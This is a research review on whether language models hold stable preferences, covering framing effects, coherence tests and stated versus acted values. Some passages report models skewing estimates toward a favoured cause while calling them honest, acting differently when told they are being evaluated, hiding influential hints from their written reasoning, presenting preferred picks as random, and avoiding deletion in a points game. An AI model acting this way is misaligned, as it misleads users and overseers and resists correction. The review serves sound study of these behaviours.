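Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open models with questions based on each of the four conditions. To test continuity, for example, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the probability of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in five-point steps. A consistent chooser switches to the gamble and doesn't switch back. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met the conditions more often than models that didn't, across model families and sizes.

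The result is weaker evidence of orderly preferences than it appears. The questions on continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize money, so a model could pass by calculating average payoffs, which reasoning plainly helps with. But the same pattern appeared in later tests that gave no goal. With reasoning on, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average, and it showed almost no loss aversion. Without reasoning, many models' choices barely depended on which option was worth more.

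Slower reasoning didn't remove other oddities. Most of the models nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture, a much stronger preference than people show. They also named a lower price for selling a mug than for buying one, the reverse of the human endowment effect. Describing the mug as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy raised the selling price, but it stayed below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them quote a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves.

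Checking the four conditions also can't reveal a framing effect, because they treat an option as a list of outcomes and probabilities and do not depend on its wording. A model could meet all four among questions that mention survivors, and all four among questions that mention deaths, and still choose differently in the two cases.

### Instructions and training that reduce bias

Telling a model to be rational has had little effect, as the rational-investor prompt showed, so researchers have tried more specific instructions. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 1.5 percent of the answer scale, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

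A more promising method supplies the wording that the model hasn't seen. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) apply it to social stereotypes, where a model may respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". The model considers the question in the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair answer, and then revises its first answer, a process they compare to System 2. On a standard set of questions about stereotypes, bias was on average twice as large under negative wording as under positive wording. The method cut this gap by 92 percent and the overall bias by 93 percent, averaged over eight small models. Other instructions against bias often lowered average bias without closing the gap.

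However, the correct answer to all these questions was "unknown", because the stories left out the facts needed to answer. Guidelines that make a model more willing to answer "unknown" would remove the bias under both wordings, and therefore the gap between them. The disease problem has no such safe answer, so a model given both versions would still have to choose a program, though it would at least be clear that the versions describe the same outcomes.

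Training can make answers more consistent without making them better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google Gemma model on 156 moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, compared them in pairs to pick the better ones, and then learned from its own choices. The researchers expected a model that argued better to judge better too.

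After training, swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict on hard dilemmas in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. But when people asked for advice about their own lives, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent. (Accepting a user's framing is different from the framing effect, which is a change in response between equivalent descriptions.) The model also did slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable, falling from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and its answers became firmer in tone, with more "must" and "should". Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt had a similar but stronger effect. Order then changed only 2.1 percent of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of replies. These results suggest that a model's verdicts can become more consistent without the model learning to question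 the user's description.

### Whether written reasoning is a second system

Dual-process theory predicts that more reasoning reduces bias, but Kraishan's results don't support this for models. One reason may be that a model produces its chain of thought in the same way as any other text, not through a separate kind of thinking. Hagendorff and colleagues compare the chain of thought to a notepad. The model rereads everything it has written before producing the next word. This helps with the bat-and-ball problem, because writing down an equation makes the next step easier. It helps much less if the model never writes down the fact it needs, such as the 400 deaths.

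A model's answer may also not depend on its written reasoning. Kraishan cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which hidden cues in a prompt changed a model's answer, while its written explanation justified that answer on other grounds. Yanda Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced them.

Tak and colleagues print examples in which a model's choice contradicted its own conclusion or calculation. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned at length that it could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. In another case, a model chose between saving one life for sure and a gamble that would save either three or five. Told to imagine being angry, it calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, and took it. Told to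 imagine being afraid, it made the same calculation but chose to save one life, citing the fear of saving nobody, although the gamble would save at least three. The fearful model was partly following its instructions, but it still used its reasoning to defend the option that was certain to save fewer lives.

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that two versions of ChatGPT, like people, rated deliberation above intuition. Their average ratings were within about half a point of people's on an 11-point scale. The models probably favor deliberation because people express this view in the text models learn from. These ratings don't show whether deliberation helps the models.

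### Being right, or having learned the answer

Someone who says that the ball costs 5 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle may care about getting it right or may have seen the puzzle before, and the way they handle a new kind of problem can show which. ChatGPT-4's accuracy without reasoning suggests that it learned the answer. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on a task where learned answers help less. The models had to invent trick questions for the reflection test, explain why any unsuccessful attempts had failed, and try again with their own advice in the prompt. The paper reports systematic failures of reflection, whereas an agent that wanted to get the task right and understood its mistake should usually have improved.

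Newer reasoning models may well have the goal of being right, in a minimal sense, since many check their work and try another method when one fails. They learned these habits in training that rewards answers software can check, which would explain why reasoning removes arithmetic errors more reliably than it removes odd prices for mugs. A goal of being right doesn't help a model choose between two defensible programs.

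A goal of being right should lead a model to avoid contradicting itself, and its chain of thought can provide evidence of this. A model told that 200 of 600 people will be saved could write down that 400 will die before it chooses, without being instructed to. Researchers could count how often this happens and whether the choices then depend less on the wording. Writing the missing number might be a learned habit, but if the model did it in unfamiliar stories and its choices became consistent, the habit would do what a goal of being right requires.

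Training a model for accuracy may also make it more consistent. Andrews describes work by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on how its forecasts turned out also made the forecasts more consistent with one another, though it wasn't trained for consistency. Forecasts that contradict one another can't all be accurate, so rewarding accuracy penalizes contradiction. Answers to the disease problem can't be corrected this way, because no later event shows that the sure program or the gamble was the wrong choice.

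## Whether models hold stable preferences across descriptions

A preference, unlike a forecast, can be checked only by how well it fits the agent's other choices and behavior. A model whose choice shifts with the wording might still have a stable underlying preference, just as the students who read the disease problem presumably agreed that fewer deaths are better. Researchers have tested for this by asking models about the same preference in many different ways. The answers are too orderly to come from a system that only reacts to the last sentence it read, but they depend on the form of the question more than the first results suggested.

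### What a stable preference would produce

| Test | What the experimenter does | What a stable preference would produce |
|---|---|---|
| One scale | Offers hundreds of outcomes, two at a time | A single number for each outcome predicts nearly all the choices |
| Cycles | Compares A with B, B with C, and C with A | Almost no loops |
| Gradual variation | Improves one feature of an option step by step | The option wins at least as often after each step |
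| Choosing and pricing | Asks which of two gambles is better and, separately, what each is worth | The chosen gamble gets the higher price |
| Stated and acted preferences | Asks for a general principle, then presents cases | The choices follow the principle |

A preference can be stable even if choices are sometimes inconsistent. Someone who likes tea better than coffee will order coffee now and then. Such slips are more common when the person likes the options almost equally, and they go in both directions. If changing the form of the question instead consistently shifts the answers in one direction, the form is affecting the answers.

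A model can score perfectly on a consistency test without having preferences. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will never produce a cycle, and one scale will fit all its choices. But rewording the options can change which one it picks, so the most useful tests change the descriptions.

### One scale for 500 outcomes

The strongest claim for stability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two events they preferred. They showed each pair in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first, and used the answers to estimate the probability that the model prefers one event to the other.

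They then assumed that each outcome x has an average value μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows a model's choices to vary. The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average about 84 percent of the time. The more accurately these averages and variances predict a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble values on a single scale.

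The predictions became more accurate as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if every choice were made by coin toss. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

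The researchers also checked whether the scale for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini held up when the presentation changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue", rephrased the question, and put it after long stretches of software code. The values correlated strongly across all these versions. The correlation across languages is the most impressive result, because translation changed every word of the options.

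These checks did not include a switch from lives saved to lives lost, as in the disease problem. A high correlation across 500 very different outcomes can also hide many reversals among similar ones. The list includes a devastating asteroid impact and a gift of $10, which any system that has learned from human text will rank the same way in every language. Choices between two programs that each save about 200 people are much closer, so small effects of wording can decide them.

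Models sometimes do better than people on tests of this kind. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in four settings, including food and investments. Its choices averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain every choice. This was higher than in comparable experiments with people. But the problems were few and simple, and a richer set of budgets would be a harder test.

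### Improving an option step by step

A scale that fits a fixed list of choices may not predict new choices. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. Otherwise, its preferences form a cycle in which it prefers the improved version to the original, the original to the alternative, and the alternative to the improved version.

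Researchers built 100 "ladders" of seven outcomes, each ordered from worst to best. In one ladder, the middle outcome is that a person is happy for ten minutes. The steps below it weaken the happiness to a faint contentment, and the steps above strengthen it to a joy greater than any the person has known. Sixteen model configurations, some of them the same model with and without reasoning, first compared the steps of each ladder with one another and picked the better step 97.3 percent of the time. They then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if its chance of choosing the ladder option never fell from one step to the next better one. On average, models passed only 59.5 percent of the time.

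An online presentation of the work, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example where GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model, chose between saving one alligator from death and happiness of increasing intensity. The model became less likely to choose happiness when it changed from mild to ordinary, and less likely again at the most intense step.

Calling these failures "incoherent" makes them sound more serious than they are. One small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, but a fall from 95 to 90 percent doesn't change which option the model prefers, so many failures are not cycles. The steps clearly affected the choices, since in about 95 percent of cases knowing the step helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The models mostly moved in the right direction, with local reversals.

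The test is also too lenient, because a model that ignores the ladder passes it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent with reasoning on, but on average its choices barely changed from step to step, so part of its score may come from insensitivity to the ladder.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1 percent. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, however, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. Ajayi and colleagues did not give the comparisons to people, who might also be inconsistent when weighing contentment against an animal's life.

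### Points against deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested how models trade off points against consequences described in the prompt as affecting the models themselves. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points, and was told that its goal was to score as many as possible. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted abilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The severity of the penalty, or the amount of free time, ran from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level. A model that weighed points against a penalty should choose 3 when the penalty is mild, then switch at some level and not choose 3 again at higher levels.

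Only 5 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six scenarios showed this trade-off clearly. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the points gradually as restrictions on its abilities grew. In the other four, the model switched sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the penalty was deletion, and GPT-4o did so when it was less computing power. Opus 4.1 gave up the points at the lowest level of deletion above zero, while Sonnet 4.5 kept them until the middle of the scale. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

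The figure of 5 in 48 measures how often models made a clear trade-off, not how often they were consistent. In about 20 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off, choices hardly changed at any level. A model that wants points, as the prompt instructed, and doesn't mind losing computing power should behave this way. The same flat line counts as coherent on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders but as a lack of preference here. The 22 combinations in which choices changed irregularly as the penalty grew are better evidence against stability.

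Mikaelson and colleagues used concrete penalties partly because of an earlier experiment by Geoff Keeling and colleagues, who described pains on a scale from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Some models in that experiment treated extremely mild pain as severe, possibly because they reacted to the word "extremely" rather than to the whole phrase.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

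People often choose the bet that is more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger payoff, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino gamblers did. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) summarizes a 1990 finding that payoffs count for more when people name a price than when they choose. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found the same reversal with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one. These reversals are robust in people, so a model that shows them does no worse than people on this test.

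In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 chose between two gambles in each of 28 pairs, one with a likelier small win and the other with a rarer large win. In separate conversations, they named a selling price for each gamble. A choice contradicted a pair of prices if the model chose the gamble it had priced lower. For a choice and a pair of prices drawn separately, the probability of a contradiction averaged 48.4 percent at the models' lowest reasoning setting and 30.7 percent at the highest.

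A model with a single wavering preference would sometimes contradict itself, but q would then equal r, and the two kinds of contradiction would be equally common. Instead, at the lowest reasoning setting, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9 percent of cases, and did the reverse in 9.5 percent. At the highest setting, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3 percent, so more reasoning made contradictions rarer but no less lopsided. The models seldom contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

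The models' reversals are therefore systematic, and they go in the same direction as people's. They could come from the same shift of attention as in people, or from copying the results of the original experiments, which are famous and used gambles with the same structure as the new ones. Testing gambles in an unfamiliar form could help to distinguish these explanations. Nobody gave the 28 pairs to people, so the rates can't show whether models reverse more often than people do.

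Prices can be inconsistent with one another even without gambles. If someone would pay $1,100 a month for one apartment and $900 for another, a payment of $200 a month should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for judgments like these about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies across the models. Because the models were estimating what a person would pay from a description of that person's tastes, the result is a problem for travel and shopping assistants but weaker evidence about whether the models have preferences of their own.

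### What models say and what they choose

A model may endorse a principle and then choose against it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each phrased ten ways, and then gave them concrete cases. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's gap was 0.20 on questions of equality and fairness and 0.62 on questions about returning favors.

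Some of these gaps are not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who must choose between two women. A model can believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the higher earner. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes at work. In the matching case, a nurse walks into a room and the model must fill in "she" or "he", so either answer assigns a gender.

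People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences better through choices than through written instructions to an AI agent. Two choices predicted what a person wanted as well as the instructions did, and people often misjudged which method was more accurate. Much of the gap came from the difficulty of putting a preference into words. A model that describes its preferences badly has a problem that people have too, although models are generally good at putting things into words.

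Inconsistent preferences are harder to justify when models move from questionnaires to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard economics and psychology tasks, and again from their play in strategic games with several competing objectives. Every model gave one objective a high weight in the standard tasks and a much lower weight in the games. Concern about unequal payoffs was close to zero in both.

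The preferences a model expresses can also change with the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, ranked 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, by the choices that five families of small open models made in short answers to everyday dilemmas. They then had the models write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, most important first, and ranked the values again by position. The short-answer and long-answer rankings correlated only weakly, as did the rankings from any two lengths of long answer. Post-training made the rankings modestly more consistent. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since writers often order their arguments for rhetorical effect, and a model trained on their writing may do the same even when told to put the most important first.

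*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes several more comparisons between the values models state and the values they act on. In one of them, models looked consistent or inconsistent depending on how the researchers asked.

### Estimates that drift toward a good cause

The best evidence that models act on a preference they haven't been asked about comes from the donation bets in *Value Leakage*, in which the user and a friend give to a good or a bad cause depending on which side of a threshold the model's estimate falls. The nine questions, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes, had answers that can't be looked up. Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues set the threshold at each model's median answer without the bet, and the prompt still asked for the most accurate estimate.

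If the bet had no influence on a model, half of its estimates would favor the good cause. The researchers measured bias as 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that favor the good cause, so 0 means no influence and 1 means that every estimate favors it. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, with about 90 percent of their estimates favoring the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, with 58 percent.

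The models' written reasoning shows how the estimates moved. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was at most 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then 48 million, which it called its honest answer regardless of framing, then 41 million, and finally 36 million. Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the side of the threshold with the good outcome.

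The bias varied with the stakes in ways that mostly make sense. In four models, a bias usually remained when the note left out the bad cause or named UNICEF as the good one. It was strongest, or nearly so, when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 meters naked. When the alternative to a good cause was another round of beers, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was biased. Among five pairs of named charities, only the Claude models showed a bias, preferring Doctors Without Borders to Greenpeace and UNICEF to the Red Cross. The Claude models also favored letting the user, instead of the friend, pick the charity, so some of the apparent concern for good causes may be a habit of taking the user's side.

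Adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's Claude app cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding a sentence that described the prompt as part of an evaluation almost removed the bias in Opus 4.7 and slightly reversed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results fit two explanations. These models may have a steady preference for good outcomes that they act on less when the setting calls for care, or the preference itself may appear only in some settings.

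A simpler experiment in the same paper compared models' stated preferences with their choices. The researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick randomly between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, while presenting the choice as random. The two requests share little wording, and the second asked for a random choice, so a preference that appears in both is unlikely to be an effect of phrasing. In an exploratory test, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This is some evidence that a preferred outcome can raise effort, although better outcomes did not lead models to write better essays in the tests with writing competitions.

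### Which values hold and which shift

In moral dilemmas, a model can hold the same value but give it more or less weight depending on the description. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which breaking a rule, such as the rule against killing, would help someone. Variations spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. The average shifts were mostly 5 to 15 percentage points and almost always toward breaking the rule, so they were not noise.

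Not all of these shifts were errors. Replacing a stranger with one's own child changes the facts, and many people think it changes what is right. The other two variations, vivid suffering and spelled-out benefits, come closer to redescribing the same situation. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people shifted by 12 points for family, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for spelled-out benefits. Models were about as sensitive to context overall, but most responded most strongly to the spelled-out benefits, which moved people least. Models that kept to the rules more than others in the plain version also did so in the variations, and the shift was about the same size whatever the starting point. This is what one would expect if each model had a stable attitude to rules and the context shifted its answers from there.

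On Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, coherence depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 percent of the time on outcomes about saving lives and species, but only 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. The researchers argue that random noise would have spread the failures evenly across subjects, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. Noise could produce the same pattern, however, if the comparisons about religion were closer, because it would rarely change the choice of a model that strongly favors saving a life.

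Models' strong aversions change less with format than their fine rankings do. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of twelve tasks they would rather do, sometimes in free text and sometimes by filling in a fixed form. The tasks included engineering a lethal virus and designing a whimsical sea creature. In both models and both formats, every task stayed on the same side of the option of doing nothing, but how far above or below that option a task ranked often changed substantially with the format.

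## Whether a model's biases resemble one person or a population

Tests of stable preferences treat a model's answers as belonging together, like one person's. But preferences and goals have to belong to someone. The 307 students who read the disease problem had goals of their own, and the framing effect was a difference between two groups of them. An experimenter who averages a model's answers over 1,000 fresh conversations also gets a percentage, but it is less clear whose choices it describes. They might come from one agent that wavers, a simulated crowd, or a system that can't want any outcome.

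### What two percentages can hide

If the two groups of students were alike, the 1981 results mean that between 50 and 72 percent of students would reverse, taking the sure program when reading about survivors and the gamble when reading about deaths. If x percent would reverse, then 72 − x percent would take the sure program in both versions, because 72 percent took it in the survivor version. Similarly, 78 − x percent would gamble in both, because 78 percent gambled in the death version. The remaining x − 50 percent would switch in the opposite direction. None of these shares can be negative, so x must be between 50 and 72.

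| Choice with survivors, then with deaths | Fewest reversals (%) | Unrelated answers (%) | Most reversals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure program, then gamble | 50 | 56 | 72 |
| Sure program both times | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Gamble both times | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| Gamble, then sure program | 0 | 6 | 22 |

The 1981 data fit all three columns equally well, although the columns describe very different populations. In the first, half of the students would choose the same program under either wording, compared with 6 percent in the last.

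Now suppose a model gives the same two percentages. Fresh conversations share no memory, so their answers are independent and the middle column applies exactly. If we pair a conversation about survivors with one about deaths, the pair will show the usual reversal 56 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.78), but the pairing is arbitrary. Another 16 percent of pairs will choose the sure program both times. Among students, these might be a minority with firm views, but here they come from one set of parameters that produces varying answers under both wordings.

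A model's framing effect is easier to attribute than a human one because the gap is a property of one fixed model, not an average over people who may differ. But pooling answers to different problems brings the ambiguity back. In Chandramouli and Gernand's tests, GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 38 percent of its answers under loss wording, across four stories. It may have given mixed answers to every story, or it may have answered each one consistently but differently from the others.

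### Both versions in one conversation

If a single conversation contains both versions, the model can make its second answer consistent with its first. The first answer is influencing the second if the two reverse much less often than the 56 percent benchmark, but not if they reverse about that often.

Consistency within a conversation doesn't show that the model had a preference before the first question. Suppose the model always repeats its first answer. It would choose the sure program twice in 72 percent of conversations when the survivor version comes first, but in only 22 percent when the death version does. Every conversation would be consistent, but the choices would depend on the wording of the first question. An experimenter therefore has to run the test in both orders, because a preference that existed beforehand should lead to about the same choices either way.

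Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, asked GPT-3.5 to place itself on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative and then to rate how much concerns such as fairness, authority and purity matter to right and wrong. It called itself strongly conservative in 99.6 percent of about 1,000 runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3 percent, so it nearly always chose the extreme listed last. Its later ratings in the same conversation partly followed this label. They were closer to those of human liberals when it had called itself liberal than when it had called itself conservative, but on all three measures of distance both sets of ratings were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals.

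Goldstein compares a model that keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones to what decision theorists call a resolute chooser. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has already picked A over B and B over C. If they are resolute, they will then pick A over C, despite preferring C. Goldstein asks whether a person who bets coherently only when they remember their earlier bets would have rational beliefs and desires, and leaves the question open. For framing, the comparison suggests that a model's consistent answers within a conversation may reflect a commitment to its earlier answers and not a preference.

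### Answers that vary too little

Repeated samples from a model mostly don't differ from one another the way people do, as they would if they resembled a population. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which found GPT-3.5 more consistent than people in budget decisions, also estimated attitudes to risk, delay, sharing and food from each run of 25 decisions, and did the same for 347 Americans. The Americans' estimates were much more spread out. The main runs used a temperature of 0, and raising it widened the spread of some of the model's estimates. But telling GPT-3.5 that it was old or young, male or female, or a college graduate didn't change its estimated preferences, whereas the Americans' preferences did vary with such characteristics.

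The 100 runs of GPT-3.5 resembled 100 copies of one consistent shopper, but only under one wording. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the model's average consistency score fell from 0.998 to 0.901 for risk and from 0.997 to 0.698 for sharing money with another person. Its choices about risk almost stopped responding to price. People's consistency also fell, but by less. The researchers gave up estimating GPT-3.5's preferences under the new wording because its choices no longer fitted any sensible set of preferences.

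Park and colleagues ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 and could not analyze six of them as planned, because on a central question in each, at least 99 percent of the runs gave the same answer. They call this the "correct answer" effect because GPT-3.5 treated matters of taste or morality as if they had a correct answer. For example, every run judged it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, while 83 percent of people in a large replication did. Describing the respondent as, say, a 50-year-old Black Christian woman with an advanced degree did not change this.

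One of the six was a framing study by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people decide whether to travel to another store to save a fixed sum. More people go when the saving is on a cheap item than on an expensive one. GPT-3.5 always went, so it showed no framing effect. In another study, people judge a scarf that is expensive for a scarf to be a more generous gift than a coat that is cheap for a coat, even though the coat costs more. This effect had a Cohen's d of 0.78 in the replication with people and 9.25 in GPT-3.5, where it was so large because the model's answers were nearly uniform.

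Cohen's d grows without limit as the spread within the groups shrinks, and the percentages in the disease problem can mislead in a similar way. Suppose people's leanings toward the sure program form a bell curve, and changing the wording shifts everyone's leaning by the same amount. To take the share choosing the sure program from 72 to 22 percent, the wording must shift leanings by about 1.35 standard deviations. A model with the same average leanings but a third of the spread would choose the sure program 96 and 1 percent of the time, a gap of 95 points, although the wording shifted its leaning no more than it shifted people's. This weakens the claim that models are more sensitive to wording than people, at least when the claim relies on gaps like Llama 4 Maverick's 79 points. A model with no gap may also be sensitive to wording, if its leaning started far from the point at which its choice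 changes.

Models often exaggerate effects other than framing too. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, and they warn that models may overestimate the size of effects. The models reproduced many human findings, but Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that they also often showed effects where people show none. When Ye, Huo and colleagues ran their own tests on 25 effects, leading general models missed the human Cohen's d by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average. By comparison, the human framing effect is only about 0.6.

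A simulated crowd can also be more accurate than a human one. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) repeated an experiment on the wisdom of crowds, in which many people guess the answers to general knowledge questions. Larger models imitated the crowd no better than smaller ones, and perhaps worse, because their simulated people gave unnaturally accurate answers, a flaw the paper calls "hyper-accuracy distortion". A simulated crowd can't reproduce human anchoring on a question such as how many countries Africa has if every member already knows the answer.

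### One respondent, steadier than a person

The most direct measurement of whether a model's samples behave like one person or many comes from a study of choices between lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people and GPT-5.4 pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The stories varied at random in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. The data, weighted for representativeness, cover 2,907 Americans and 29,748 choices. Some people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, and GPT-5.4 got repeated pairs in new conversations.

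| Who made the two choices | Correlation | Same life chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61 |
| One person, weeks apart | 0.49 | 74 |
| A person and GPT-5.4 answering directly | 0.33 | 66 |
| A person and GPT-5.4 reasoning first | 0.36 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 twice, answering directly | 0.83 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 twice, reasoning first | 0.88 | 94 |

The percentages follow from the correlations if the two lives are about equally popular on average. Two conversations with GPT-5.4 agree far more often than two people do, and more often than one person repeats their own earlier choice. To separate inconsistency from differences in taste, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a respondent sometimes follows a fixed preference and otherwise picks at random. If the share of random picks is n, the correlation between repeated choices is (1 − n)². By this estimate, 30 percent of people's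 picks are random, compared with 9 or 6 percent of GPT-5.4's. After removing the randomness, they estimate that on average about 20 percent of people prefer the less popular life in a pair.

By this measure, GPT-5.4 is much more like one respondent than a population. The researchers estimate that it picks the life most Americans prefer in 86 to 92 percent of pairs, which makes it an unusual respondent, one who shares the majority's view on nearly everything. They asked it to choose as a person would, so its consistency may reflect a stable estimate of what people want rather than a stable preference of its own. It also could not easily imitate a particular person. Giving it a respondent's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about attitudes did not meaningfully improve its match with people's choices.

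GPT-5.4 also had a layout bias that depended on whether it reasoned before answering. People's choices depended slightly on which life came first on the page. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, this effect was in the opposite direction and about five times as strong. When it reasoned first, the effect was in the same direction as people's and 1.7 times as strong. The same parameters thus produced opposite biases, each measurable over thousands of conversations.

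### Turning a model into somebody

Researchers have tried to make a model answer like different people by describing a person in each prompt. The most detailed attempts are digital twins, which imitate particular respondents. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put each person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the person's answers, the twins scored 0.75 and random answers scored 0.63. But a prompt with no personal information scored 0.73, and one with only demographic facts also scored 0.75.

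Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled averaged about 0.20. It was 0.15 with demographic facts alone and 0.08 with no information, so the long questionnaires helped slightly to tell people apart. The twins also varied less than the people and tended to be "hyper-rational". Pilli and Nallur's test, in which models predicted people's choices after a demanding conversation, was easier because a model can reproduce a group's framing effect without knowing which members will show it.

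Some newer models are trained directly on human choices. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, was trained on people's trial-by-trial choices in psychology experiments. But Schröder and colleagues found that its answers differed from people's when a small change in wording changed a question's meaning. Ye and colleagues trained their model, Chiron, to reproduce how answers vary from person to person. Journals rarely publish individual answers, so the researchers created artificial respondents whose answers match the published averages and spreads, and trained Chiron on those. On 15 studies held out of training, Chiron's average error in Cohen's d was 0.22. It predicted individuals' answers with an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for leading general models.

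Developers can therefore train a model to resemble a population, but its biases are then useless as evidence of its own preferences. If Chiron chose the sure program 72 percent of the time with one wording and 22 percent with the other, it would be doing what its training rewarded, whatever its own preferences were.

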